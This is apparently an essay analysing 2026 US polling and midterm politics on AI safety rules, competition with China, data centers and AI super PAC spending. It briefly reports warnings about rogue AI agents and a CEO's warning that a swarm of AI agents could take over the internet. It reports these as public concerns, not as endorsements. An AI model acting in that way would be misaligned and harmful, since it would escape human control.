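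Pew's figure of 77%, which covers the same two levels of importance and more, is much higher, probably in large part because of the extra answer options. Many people who call American leadership "somewhat important" seem to prefer shared progress when a pollster offers it as an answer. That fits the AP-NORC finding that fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy.

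Respondents also rated how much six aspects of Chinese AI progress concerned them, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives net concern, which is the percentage who answered 3 or 4 minus the percentage who answered 1 or 2. A score of 50 means 75% answered 3 or 4 and 25% answered 1 or 2. The table leaves out the oldest generation, which had only 43 respondents.

| Aspect of Chinese progress | Boomers | Gen X | Millennials | Gen Z |
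|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 83 | 74 | 52 | 18 |
| Surveillance | 76 | 63 | 57 | 38 |
| Superintelligence | 77 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Military | 77 | 59 | 32 | 36 |
| Manufacturing | 54 | 44 | 13 | 8 |
| Biological research | 51 | 38 | 15 | −4 |

In all four generations, security threats caused more concern than manufacturing, the item closest to jobs. But Americans don't always rank military dangers from China above economic ones. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 56% saw China's growing economic power as the greater threat to the United States, while 29% chose its growing military power. AI may bring to mind different dangers than trade does, or "manufacturing" may be too narrow to capture people's economic fears.

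Older generations were generally much more concerned, which matches Pew's survey, where older adults attached more importance to leading in AI. The Gen Z scores are imprecise because they come from 122 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 points on a net score.

American Compass asked respondents who opposed chip exports to China, either entirely or for all but older chips, which argument for restrictions was the most compelling. Across both groups, about 37% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. About 22% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies and then pushes them out, and 23% thought none of the arguments was good. The argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead came last, at about 17%.

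These people were explaining their views on exports, not safety rules, and the most popular argument combined a security threat with a judgment about China's political system. Still, their answers suggest that people wary of China often care more about keeping a dangerous technology away from its government than about how far ahead the United States is. Someone with that priority could support both export controls and strict rules at home, since neither requires American companies to move faster.

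### Feelings about China

How much a Chinese lead worries Americans should also depend on their opinion of China, which has become less negative. Pew Research Center (2026) found in March 2026 that 27% had a favorable view of the country, up from 21% in 2021 and a low of 14% in 2023. The share with an unfavorable view fell from 83% in 2023 to 71% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) reports that fewer people called China an enemy than in 2025, though most still saw it as a competitor.

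Pew polled Americans on the subject again from September 14 to 20, asking 1,168 adults to rate China on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (as cold as possible) to 100 (as warm as possible). *Americans' views of China have warmed in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that feelings had warmed since 2021 but were still mostly cold, and that they differed sharply by party and generation.

A change of this size would probably weaken the argument about China only slightly. In spring 2024, when 81% of Americans had an unfavorable view of China, mentioning China lowered support for limits on AI by 16 points in the survey by America's New Majority Project. If the effect shrank in proportion to the share of Americans with unfavorable views, it would have been about 14 points in 2026.

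Many Americans who are wary of China still want more economic cooperation with it. American Compass classified 39% of its respondents as strong "China hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and at least some chip exports. Of these hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal with President Xi Jinping that would increase economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

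Few Americans expect AI to improve U.S.-China relations. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on those relations over the next ten years, 43% expected a negative impact, 22% expected an equal mix, and 30% were unsure. The positive share was the smallest for any of the 13 subjects Annenberg covered in its two surveys that year.

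The press release's label is misleading, because the item in Annenberg's topline was "U.S. competition with China." A respondent could have taken a negative impact to mean that the United States would fall behind, that the rivalry would become more hostile, or both. Adults 65 and over were the least likely to expect a negative impact, at 36%, compared with 44% or 45% in each younger group. Older people care most about leading, so this result would be surprising if everyone had read the item as a question about who would win.

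A Fox News poll from April also suggests that many people had hostility in mind. When Fox asked about American competitiveness with other countries, 38% said AI mostly helped. The questions differ in several ways, including Annenberg's ten-year horizon, but the gap between Fox's 38% and Annenberg's 5% is hard to explain if both groups were thinking about American economic strength.

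## How much AI weighed in the 2026 midterm elections

Most Americans wanted AI safety rules in 2026, but hardly any called AI the country's most important problem. In July, 2% of likely voters named AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% named it the second biggest, according to Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The July question comes close to measuring how important voters consider AI relative to other issues, while the September question measured concern, which may not affect a person's vote.

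### High concern and low priority

In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about AI's threat to human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Most respondents (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," while 9% were opposed. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until safety evaluations were possible, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

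The question about standards mentioned no rival, and respondents didn't have to rank safety standards against anything else they wanted from the government.

Puck's survey did make people rank issues. From July 9 to 13, it gave 1,004 likely voters a list of 16 issues in random order. The table shows some of the results.

| Issue | Biggest | Biggest or second biggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
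| Political corruption | 17% | 30% |
| The state of democracy | 10% | 19% |
| Immigration | 10% | 18% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | 22% |
| Health care | 5% | 13% |
| National security | 4% | 9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |
| Environment and climate change | 2% | 6% |
| Abortion | 1% | 2% |

If the two surveys had covered the same people, and everyone who put AI among their top two issues was also concerned about human survival, 69% of respondents would have been concerned about survival but put two other issues first. That is about 95% of those concerned. The comparison is rough because the surveys were more than two months apart and only Puck's was limited to likely voters.

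These people may have been consistent, since someone can believe that AI might threaten humanity one day and still think that grocery prices are the bigger problem this year. It is also easy to call oneself "somewhat concerned" when a pollster raises the subject.

AI looks much more important when people can choose several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. These figures total 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three issues.

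Answers about the Iran war show how much the question format matters. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% counted the war among the most important issues. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of competitive House districts, only 2% chose it as the top priority for Congress, and 1% chose AI. The 35% and 1% figures for AI can both be accurate, because the first includes everyone who gave AI some weight and the second includes only those who put it first.

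### Whether AI became more important after September

In September 2026, resignations at AI companies and warnings about rogue AI agents brought the risks of AI to wider attention. The best way to tell whether they made AI a bigger election issue would be to compare answers to the same importance question, from the same pollster, before and after. No such pair of results seems to be public. The available measures all differ:

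| Poll | Date | What people chose or rated | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | May | Top priority for Congress, one choice | 1% |
| Pew Research Center | July | Issue they wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | Below 4% |
| Puck | July | Biggest issue facing the country, one choice | 2% |
| Poll for Alex Bores's group | September | 13 issues that voters care about | Last place |
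| AP-NORC | October | Most important issues in their vote, several choices | 35% |
| Gallup | October | Importance of data center construction to their vote | 30% "extremely important" |

The jump from 2% in July to 35% in October comes largely from the change in format, so it isn't evidence of a trend. Gallup's 30% is about data centers, not AI in general.

Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) used an open-ended question, so the wording didn't remind anyone of AI. Pew's chart includes only answers that at least 4% of registered voters gave, and AI is not among them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among the issues they cared about. Bores, a New York politician who made his name on AI safety, had just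 launched the organization that commissioned the poll, and it would have liked a different result.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good, little changed from March. People might still have become more worried about catastrophe, or given their existing worries more weight.

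An increase from a very low level would also be hard to detect. Only about 20 people in Puck's survey, or 2%, named AI as the biggest issue. The survey's reported margin of error, 3.6 points, implies a design effect of about 1.35, which gives a margin of about 1 point on the 2%. A second survey of the same size would have to find about 4% for the increase to be clearly more than chance. The share of voters who cared most about AI could have grown by half in September without an ordinary poll detecting it.

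Polls of people who voted in November rule out a very large rise. The AP Voter Poll interviewed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten called the economy the country's top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). Immigration and health care each got about one in ten, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). That leaves about one voter in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

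A Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election also suggests that AI was the top factor for few voters. Asked for the top factor in their vote, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves at most 13% for all other subjects combined, including AI, health care and the Iran war.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

An issue can affect votes only if people see a difference between the candidates. In early 2026 most voters saw little difference between the parties on AI. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 (The Washington Times, 2026). *Poll*, NBC's own account of the survey, reports that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite (Smith, 2026).

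When NBC asked which party handled AI better, 20% said the Republicans, 19% said the Democrats, 33% said neither and 24% said they were about the same. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports these figures and quotes the Republican pollster Bill McInturff as saying that AI was "up for grabs" as a political issue.

In an April Fox News poll, 51% of respondents chose the Democrats on the same subject and 46% chose the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Both shares were much higher than in the NBC poll because nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, compared with 39% of NBC's respondents. Among that 39%, the split was about as even, with 51% choosing the Republicans and 49% the Democrats.

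The public still favored neither party on AI that summer. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and AP-NORC's September poll found similar doubts among each party's own supporters.

Voters were also less sure about President Trump's record on AI than about his record on other subjects. In Puck's survey, 30% approved of his handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure, while only 3% were unsure about his handling of the economy. A candidate who attacked Trump's AI policy would have had to explain it to many voters first, whereas most already had an opinion about prices.

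The public was evenly split over which party to trust on AI. This gave both parties an opportunity, but the issue was also risky because a party that promised strict rules could not assume that voters would believe it. Many voters who wanted rules had no obvious party to reward.

### AI money in the primaries

AI companies and their critics treated the elections as important even though most voters didn't base their votes on AI. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm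 for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Their biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI systems. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together, that was nearly 30% of all spending by AI super PACs. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

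A primary is a better test of an issue than a general election because party loyalty can't decide it. Bores's defeat shows that a well-known record on AI safety and a great deal of money were not enough to win. It doesn't show that voters rejected AI rules. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about it had at least two candidates to choose from. The defeat also doesn't show that Leading the Future's money beat Bores, since his supporters spent almost twice as much.

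### The general election results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its results there are little evidence of voters' views of AI. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this problem using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending in safe seats can earn a future lawmaker's goodwill without changing the result.

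The competitive races are more informative. The table lists those with AI spending that had a winner by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of that spending went to primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
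| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
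| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

Leading the Future lost its largest competitive race, in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million, according to Stan. It had also supported Buckhout in her North Carolina primary, and the Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, later helped defeat her. In Colorado, Public First opposed Evans, who lost.

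Republicans lost eight of these nine races, whichever side of the AI debate had supported them, so the losses don't show that voters punished candidates with ties to the AI industry. Public First had backed Marques, who lost in Alabama despite a new district map that favored Republicans. The one Republican winner, Ricketts, also had Public First's support, but he ran against an independent in Nebraska.

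The national swing against Republicans explains the pattern better than AI does. WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, while just under two in ten wanted it to express support. A Republican with no money from AI groups would have faced the same opposition. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans in similar places who had no support from AI groups.

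The results do weaken the idea that the industry can reliably defeat candidates who favor regulation. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing their tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties.

### Data centers, electricity and jobs

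Much of that backlash concerned data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers helped Democrats win key races. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline," a nickname about construction rather than the dangers of powerful AI.

In Gallup's spring survey, seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). On midterm election day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

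The data center votes are the clearest sign in the election that opinion about an AI-related subject can have direct consequences. But a ballot measure lets people vote on an issue even when it isn't their priority. Someone who cares most about the cost of living can choose a candidate for Congress on that basis and still vote against a data center on the same day. The results show what voters wanted, but not that they would have chosen a candidate because of the issue.

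Opposition to data centers is also not the same as support for AI safety rules. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and only 27% wanted a pause. In the same group, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one. Many of them evidently wanted AI development to continue, but not near their homes.

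People can object to a data center because of noise, water use, pollution or their electricity bill. In *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. One Republican they interviewed thought that data centers helped keep the country competitive but worried about their electricity use, which safety tests for AI models would not address.

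In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a local data center ban was lower when the alternative included AI guardrails, so some voters may oppose data centers partly because they distrust AI. Voting against a data center is also one of the few ways they can vote on AI.

Worries about jobs and electricity prices make it harder to measure how much AI mattered. A voter who fears losing work to AI might tell a pollster that the biggest issue is "jobs and the economy," and one who blames data centers for a higher electricity bill might say "cost of living." The 2% in Puck's survey would include neither voter. So AI may have influenced more votes than issue rankings suggest, but mainly through economic worries that rules on dangerous AI systems would not address.

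### Why politicians can disregard a majority

A simple calculation shows why a popular position may be worth few votes. Suppose that two candidates disagree about strict AI rules, and that a small share of voters choose between them on this issue alone. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly, the candidate who favors the rules gains:

change in lead = *s* × (*f* − *o*)

Here *s* is the share of all voters who decide on AI alone, *f* is the proportion of those voters who favor the rules, and *o* is the proportion who oppose them. If *s* is 2%, *f* is 80% and *o* is 20%, the candidate's lead grows by 1.2 points. If *s* is 10% and support for the rules is the same, the lead grows by 6 points.

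A gain of 1.2 points could decide a very close race, but an opposing ad campaign could easily erase it. Ads that persuaded 1% of all voters to switch candidates would cut the lead by 2 points, and they could be about something other than AI. A cautious politician might decide that a popular position on AI was not worth the risk. The threat of such spending can be enough to influence politicians. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and AI super PACs could gain influence in the same way.

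An issue can still matter in an election when few voters put it first. Abortion was the biggest issue for just 1% in Puck's survey, fewer than AI, but few candidates for Congress would feel free to ignore it. The parties have long taken opposing positions on abortion, and organized groups on both sides tell their supporters how each candidate has voted. Most voters can't yet connect their views on AI to a party in that way.

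Politicians also act on what they think voters care about. In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms. Only 6% expected AI or data centers to be, and that share was almost the same among Democratic and Republican staff (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). An aide who believes this has little reason to tell a member of Congress that opposing safety rules will lose votes, even after seeing a poll in which 86% favor such rules.

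When voters give AI little weight, politicians are freer to follow their own beliefs, their party's leaders or their donors. Some will side with the majority and support AI rules for those reasons.

A steady rise in the share of voters who name AI as a top issue, in the same pollster's surveys and with the same wording, would suggest that public opinion was gaining influence. Another poll with 80% or 90% in favor of rules would add little evidence of this. The rise would have to reflect concern about AI itself, since more anger about data centers could leave the politics of safety rules unchanged. A growing share of voters who trusted one party more on AI would also matter, because it would give the other party something to lose.

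Evidence from elections would be stronger still. The most useful contests would be primaries between a candidate who supports safety rules and one who clearly opposes them. The race between Bores and Lasher did not offer that choice. If supporters of the rules did better in such primaries than their money and name recognition would predict, politicians would have reason to notice. Lawmakers from competitive districts have the most to fear from a small group of people who vote on AI alone, so researchers could then check whether these lawmakers became more likely to vote for safety rules than those in safe seats.

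## Why national leaders argued for the race while voters preferred rules

In a September 2026 poll of likely voters, 76% said safety was their priority in AI and 12% said innovation. The day before the poll began, President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX." Such a gap has five common explanations: few people vote on the issue, donors have more influence than voters, leaders know more about China, polls exaggerate how settled opinion is, or leaders misjudge what voters want. The first has the best evidence, but it better explains why leaders could ignore the majority than why they wanted a race.

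### What Trump, Sacks and Cruz argued

When Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI oversight. He didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Pew Research Center notes that he has said the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

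Swartz names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks as leaders who argued that regulation could cost the United States its lead. Cruz stressed the danger of Chinese surveillance, Sacks focused on the number of state laws, and Trump mostly talked about winning. ABC7 San Francisco reports that Trump also argued on September 13, 2026, that winning would help address the risks of AI. Anyone who accepts that argument can put safety first and still support the race, but trade-off questions don't usually offer that position.

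The same day, Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would not happen, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On September 14 he took a much harder line, writing on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

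Sacks also treated the alarm as manufactured. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest backlash was a coordinated operation connected to the election.

Trump sounded more flexible after Republican losses in the midterms. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails," according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Later that month, he rejected global AI regulation while President Xi Jinping called for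 cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump's statements changed less between September and November than the words "hoax" and "guardrails" suggest. He had already accepted guardrails in principle the day before he called the risks a hoax. On both occasions he was answering an interviewer's question and did not specify a rule he would support. The election may have softened his tone, but his statements are weak evidence that his policy changed.

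### Leaders who wanted more caution

Many of the people building AI disagreed with Trump. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, sided with Trump and said people were too alarmed.

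Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would request regulation that could bankrupt them. They may have believed their own warnings. They may also have seen that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller competitors. Leaders could have had both motives, so their calls for a slowdown do not prove that the danger was real, but they make it harder to dismiss AI safety as a concern of people who know nothing about the industry.

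Some Republicans in the states also wanted rules. According to POLITICO's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts to block state AI laws and pushed for an AI "bill of rights," which failed. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome."

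Most voters disagreed with the people who controlled federal policy and with their allies in part of the industry, but leaders were not united.

### How wide the gap was

Asking officials and the public the same trade-off question would measure the gap best, but surveys that do this for AI are hard to find. *Trump and AI* (2026), the source of the 76% figure, provides a substitute. On September 15 and 16, its 1,007 online respondents said whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI, and then which they thought Trump prioritized.

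| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I prioritize safety | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| I prioritize innovation | 12% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Trump prioritizes safety | 13% | 3% | 28% | 9% |
| Trump prioritizes innovation | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |

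Among all voters, 76% prioritized safety and 13% said that Trump did, a difference of 63 points. Among Republicans the difference was 45 points. Since 55% of all voters thought that Trump put innovation first, at least 31% (76 + 55 − 100) must have thought this while putting safety first themselves.

These figures measure the gap voters saw, and about a third of them weren't sure what Trump prioritized. The question about their own priority also made safety very easy to choose, because it mentioned neither a drawback nor China. Of the people who picked a side, 86% chose safety, whereas Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment chose it about 65% of the time. The 76% figure therefore shows what people valued, but not how many would accept a Chinese lead.

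The poll's sponsor is unknown because the topline doesn't name one. Its sample description closely resembles the one in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the AI Policy Institute's *Toplines House* (2026) also reports weighting by attention checks. Both groups want stricter AI rules. One of them may have paid for the poll, or another sponsor may have hired the same polling firm. Their toplines begin with questions about gender and education, whereas this one begins with Trump's job approval and ends after four questions, so it could be an extract from a longer survey. If so, the sponsor may have left out results it didn't like.

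Other polls found similar ratings of Trump's handling of AI, so a large distortion in that part of the survey is unlikely. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% said in September that he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% said he had handled it well. In a November Reuters/Ipsos survey, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

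In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations (quoted in Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

The parties differed more over how serious the danger was than over which goal came first. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap between the parties was 24 points, compared with 7 points on prioritizing safety. If the two polls had covered the same people, at least 44% of Republicans (73 − 29) would have put safety first without calling the risks very serious. A leader could probably ignore that preference without angering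 the people who held it.

### The low cost of ignoring the majority

The idea that leaders ignored voters because few people vote on AI is right only if few people do vote on it, leaders know this, and they would move toward the majority if more people did.

The midterm polls support the first premise, since hardly any voters ranked AI as their top issue. The second premise also seems right, because few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues.

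Trump in particular risked little within his own party. Although 73% of Republicans prioritized safety, only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI policy, so at least 55% prioritized safety without disapproving. Slightly fewer Republicans disapproved of his AI policy than of his overall performance as president (18% against 23%). His approval on AI was much lower than his overall approval because 42% of Republicans weren't sure what to think of his AI policy.

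The third premise is doubtful for Trump, because he also defied public opinion on issues that voters cared about more. Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, reports that Americans opposed the Iran war by 48% to 35% when it began and by 56% to 36% in September. Only a third of adults approved of his handling of tariffs. Trump had won the presidency twice without following the polls, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Pressure does sometimes work on him, as when he resisted releasing the Epstein files and then reversed himself. But he might still have favored the race even if AI had been as important to voters as the war.

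The premise fits members of Congress who face reelection better. Even they have less reason to support rules when voters give the issue little weight, but that doesn't give them a reason to oppose rules. Leaders' own beliefs probably explain much of their opposition. Basu argues that the case for AI suited Trump's instincts almost perfectly because it combined a race the country was winning, a booming stock market and huge construction projects with a group of experts telling him no.

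Popular proposals also often fail. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Proposals with 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time. The American system gives opponents many chances to block a law, so a popular AI bill could fail even if most leaders had no strong views about China. But that record doesn't explain why Trump tried to stop the states from writing their own rules.

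### Donors and lobbyists

Another possible explanation is that AI companies and investors have more influence than voters do. This could explain the gap only if they used most of that influence against safety rules and it changed what leaders did.

The industry's money went to both sides, as the spending in the New York primary showed. OpenAI's leaders were also divided. Its president funded Leading the Future, while its chief executive called for AI development to slow down.

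Showing that the money changed leaders' minds is even harder, because donors prefer to support politicians who already agree with them. A senator who opposes AI rules and receives a donation from an AI investor might have opposed them anyway. Access alone can't explain Trump's position either. ABC News reports that Altman met Trump at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, and that Trump telephoned Huang during a live interview a few days later. Trump publicly agreed with Huang and rejected Altman's warnings.

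Political scientists disagree about how much the rich influence policy in general. Gilens and Page found that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or no independent influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same data and found a much smaller advantage for the rich. The rich and the middle class agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and when they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

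The preferences of better-off people would move AI policy only part of the way toward the race. They had a weaker preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, but they probably still preferred it to innovation. Wealthy technology investors may have very different views, which a survey of professionals can't measure.

The best argument for the donor explanation is that donors can delay a bill without changing public opinion. They only need to persuade a few committee chairs or party leaders, and voters may never hear about it. Polls and election results can't rule this out. Records of lobbying on particular bills would be better evidence, especially if they showed that lawmakers dropped a safety requirement soon after companies objected to it.

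### What leaders may know about China

Presidents receive intelligence briefings, and most voters know little about the state of Chinese AI. Leaders might therefore favor the race for good reasons that poll respondents have never heard.

Few Americans knew that their country's AI models were ahead. Learning this would not necessarily turn people against safety rules, because a lead also allows time for safety tests.

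Expert knowledge doesn't seem to lead to opposition to regulation either. In Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 58% of the public and 56% of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, and expertise in AI is different from expertise in Chinese policy, but the near-identical results are evidence against attributing the public's view to ignorance.

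The company heads knew more than almost anyone about how fast American AI was advancing, and several still wanted to slow down. But their position is partly compatible with Trump's. Altman wrote that companies would need the government's help with international coordination, which suggests he did not want American companies to slow down alone while China continued.

Trump's actions don't fit this explanation well. A leader who mainly feared that China would ignore the rules should have welcomed an attempt to negotiate rules for both countries, at least if compliance could be checked. Trump instead rejected global regulation. He also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, according to Reuters. Since 2023, however, companies there have had to submit chatbots for a government security assessment before offering them to the public. These assessments show that Chinese developers were regulated,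 but they are largely about political content, so they aren't evidence that China regulates dangerous capabilities strictly.

Leaders could still reply that a promise from China would be worthless because nobody could verify it, and that they have supporting secret evidence, which the public can't check. Most voters in the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project also didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an AI agreement, so leaders and voters may not be far apart on whether to trust China. They may differ mainly in how they weigh the risk of falling behind against the danger from AI. Intelligence about China can help a president estimate the first risk, but it can't settle how much danger from AI is worth accepting to avoid it.

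### How settled public opinion is

Perhaps leaders were right to discount the polls because many people had no firm opinion. Polls provide good evidence that views of AI could change quickly. In September 2026, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. By early October the figures were 46% and 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

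AI's net rating swung by 10 points within a month. Part of the swing could be chance. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points before accounting for weighting. Still, the swing is a reason not to assume that the public's feelings about AI were fixed.

Even as AI became more popular, support for more regulation had grown since the previous December in Navigator's polls. People may have liked AI more because they had found it useful, and still wanted the government to control it. Leaders would have been wrong to take AI's growing popularity as a sign that people no longer wanted rules.

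A majority can be real even if many of its members hold their views weakly. If most of the 76% had answered at random, safety and innovation would have received similar shares. Polls by Fox News, Gallup and a Republican pollster found the same preference using different samples and wording. In the two days after Trump's "hoax" posts on September 14, 73% of Republicans still prioritized safety. His message had little time to spread, so this is only a limited test of whether he could change their minds.

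The explanation works better when people have to choose between rules and keeping the lead over China. Support for limits fell sharply in the 2024 survey once the pollsters raised China, and the September 2026 Politico poll found the public split. Leaders can reasonably say that no stable majority has agreed to give up the lead, but not that most people want a race without rules. Only a third of voters in the 2024 survey chose speed, even after the questions about China.

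### Whether leaders misread voters

Politicians often misjudge public opinion. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed thousands of state politicians and found that those in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate.

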